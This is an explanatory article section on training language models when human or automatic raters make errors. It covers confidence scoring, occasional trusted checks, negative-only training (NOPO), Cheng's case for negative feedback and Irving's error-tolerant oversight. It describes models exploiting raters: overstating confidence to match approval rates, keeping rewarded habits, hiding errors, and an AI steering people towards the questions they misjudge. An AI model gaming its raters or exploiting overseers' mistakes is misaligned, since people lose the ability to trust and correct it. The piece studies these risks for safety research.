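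Scoring confidence no longer works if fallible raters supply *v*. Suppose the model's answers are right 30% of the time, and raters approve every right answer and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve 58% of its answers, so the model gets the most reward by stating 58% confidence. That confidence matches the raters' approval rate but overstates how often the model is right. Scoring confidence therefore suits questions with reliable answer keys, and developers have to hope that good calibration carries over to other questions.

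### Adding a few trusted checks

If reliable verdicts are expensive, a developer can use them for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic task, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Where the faulty checker caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on one step in ten mostly fixed it. Training was slower than usual but no longer got stuck. Where the faulty checker caused a collapse, using the perfect checker on one step in ten delayed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required using the perfect checker on one step in two.

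When training plateaus, the model learns very little from the faulty checker's steps, so the perfect checker provides nearly all of the useful signal, even if it is rarely used. When training collapses, the faulty checker's steps move the model away from correct arithmetic, and nine of them outweigh one step from the perfect checker.

Each run had 500 steps of 256 answers, so using trusted verdicts on one step in ten requires 12,800 verdicts, and using them on one in two requires 64,000. If an expert took three minutes per verdict, the plateau would require 640 hours of work and the collapse 3,200.

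It would therefore make sense to use the first few expert hours to diagnose the developer's problem, by having experts judge a small sample of answers at intervals during training. If the reward is rising while true accuracy has levelled off, regular expert checks may be worth paying for. If accuracy is falling, it is probably better to stop training and repair the ratings. This advice rests on one arithmetic task with a checker that never made mistakes, whereas real experts do.

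In most of these runs, the model also kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded while doing the arithmetic correctly. An unnecessary "Certainly" before a correct sum is harmless. But if raters have rewarded a confident tone, experts who check only the facts may leave the model sounding certain when it is guessing, so they would need to rate the tone too.

### Learning only from rejections

A developer can sometimes trust one kind of verdict more than the other. A program that fails a unit test is wrong if the test is sound, but a program that passes may still have faults the test doesn't cover. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in five sets of problems. At least 95.8% of the rejected answers were wrong, but so were 20% to 78% of the approved ones, depending on the problems and the model.

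Their method, NOPO, never rewards an approved answer directly. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training makes the rejected ones less likely. Two limits keep training from pushing too hard against rejected answers. The push against an answer weakens once the model writes it less often than it did at the start. Training also multiplies the push by the share of the 16 answers that were approved. If 12 were approved, the four rejected answers get 75% of the full push. If none were approved, the model learns nothing from that question, because it has no example of what to write instead.

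The table shows the percentage of programming problems in the CodeContests set that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. GRPO, the standard method, learns from approvals as well as rejections.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| GRPO | 37% | 44% | 49% |
| NOPO | 27% | 50% | 67% |

With many attempts, NOPO did much better, apparently because, unlike GRPO, it didn't narrow the model's range of answers. But on a single attempt, which is all a chatbot user usually gets, NOPO barely improved on the untrained model. It was also less effective when the checker missed most errors. On olympiad problems, where a language model checked the answers and caught only 9% of the wrong ones, NOPO did slightly worse than GRPO with the larger of the two models tested.

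Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, published in March, makes a general case for negative feedback. The argument has three main steps:

1. "Which answer is better?" squeezes many qualities, whose importance depends on the situation, into one choice. A model can therefore learn something that merely goes along with quality, such as agreement.
2. "What is wrong with this answer?" has separate parts that people can check one at a time, such as a false fact or a contradiction.
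3. Each prohibition rules out some answers for good. With enough of them, nearly everything that remains is acceptable.

Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirmations proves it. The paper contains no new experiments, but it cites as evidence methods that learned well from negative examples alone, including one that matched standard training on mathematics.

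The argument is weaker for human raters because they often reject answers that express honest uncertainty. In the discussion of audits, an imaginary rater judged plain and hedged answers. That rater would be right in 91% of approvals but only 66% of rejections, partly because most of the answers in the example were good. A developer who trained only on the rejections would be using the less reliable part of the data.

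Prohibitions can also conflict, although Cheng says they don't. When a patient is running out of medicine, "don't give medical advice you can't verify" and "don't leave someone in danger without help" rule out different replies. A model can also avoid breaking most prohibitions by saying almost nothing. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and would use negative feedback mainly for safety, facts and logic.

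Even for facts, a rejection may teach the model very little. Suppose a model gives each of 365 birthdays equally often and says "I'm not sure" 10% of the time. If a rater rejects "3 July" and that answer's probability is spread proportionally over the others, "I'm not sure" rises only to 10.02%. To learn to abstain, the model must generalise from one rejected date to all the others, or the rater must tell it that abstaining was the right answer.

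Cheng also says that Claude is less sycophantic because Anthropic trained it mainly with written principles, and cites the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. But in that study, Claude 1.3 almost always gave in when a user challenged it.

### Designing oversight that tolerates human error

All of these corrections need some trustworthy information, such as an error rate, a detector or an answer key, and a developer may have none for the hardest questions. Modelling what the rater can see helps only partly, since Lang and colleagues showed that an algorithm with a correct model of the rater's view could still select behaviour that hides errors.

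In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a different goal: designing oversight that still works when people make systematic errors. Suppose an AI defends a complicated conclusion by breaking it into small questions that people can judge, and people are reliably wrong about 1% of those questions. If the AI chooses which question they judge, it can pick from that 1% every time, but if the questions are drawn at random from a set the AI doesn't control, people will be wrong only about once in a hundred draws.

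Using several lines of argument could reduce the risk further. If three separate arguments each have a 1% chance of misleading people and we go with the majority, the verdict will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But as with raters' votes, if one misconception affects all three arguments, the risk goes back to 1%.

An approach like this could work without anyone knowing in advance where people go wrong, but only if their errors are rare among the questions they are asked, the AI can't steer them towards those errors, and a true conclusion has enough separate support to survive a few bad verdicts. Nobody has proved that these conditions hold when people judge the work of a capable AI. The second is especially doubtful, because an AI that learns from people's verdicts also learns where they make mistakes.
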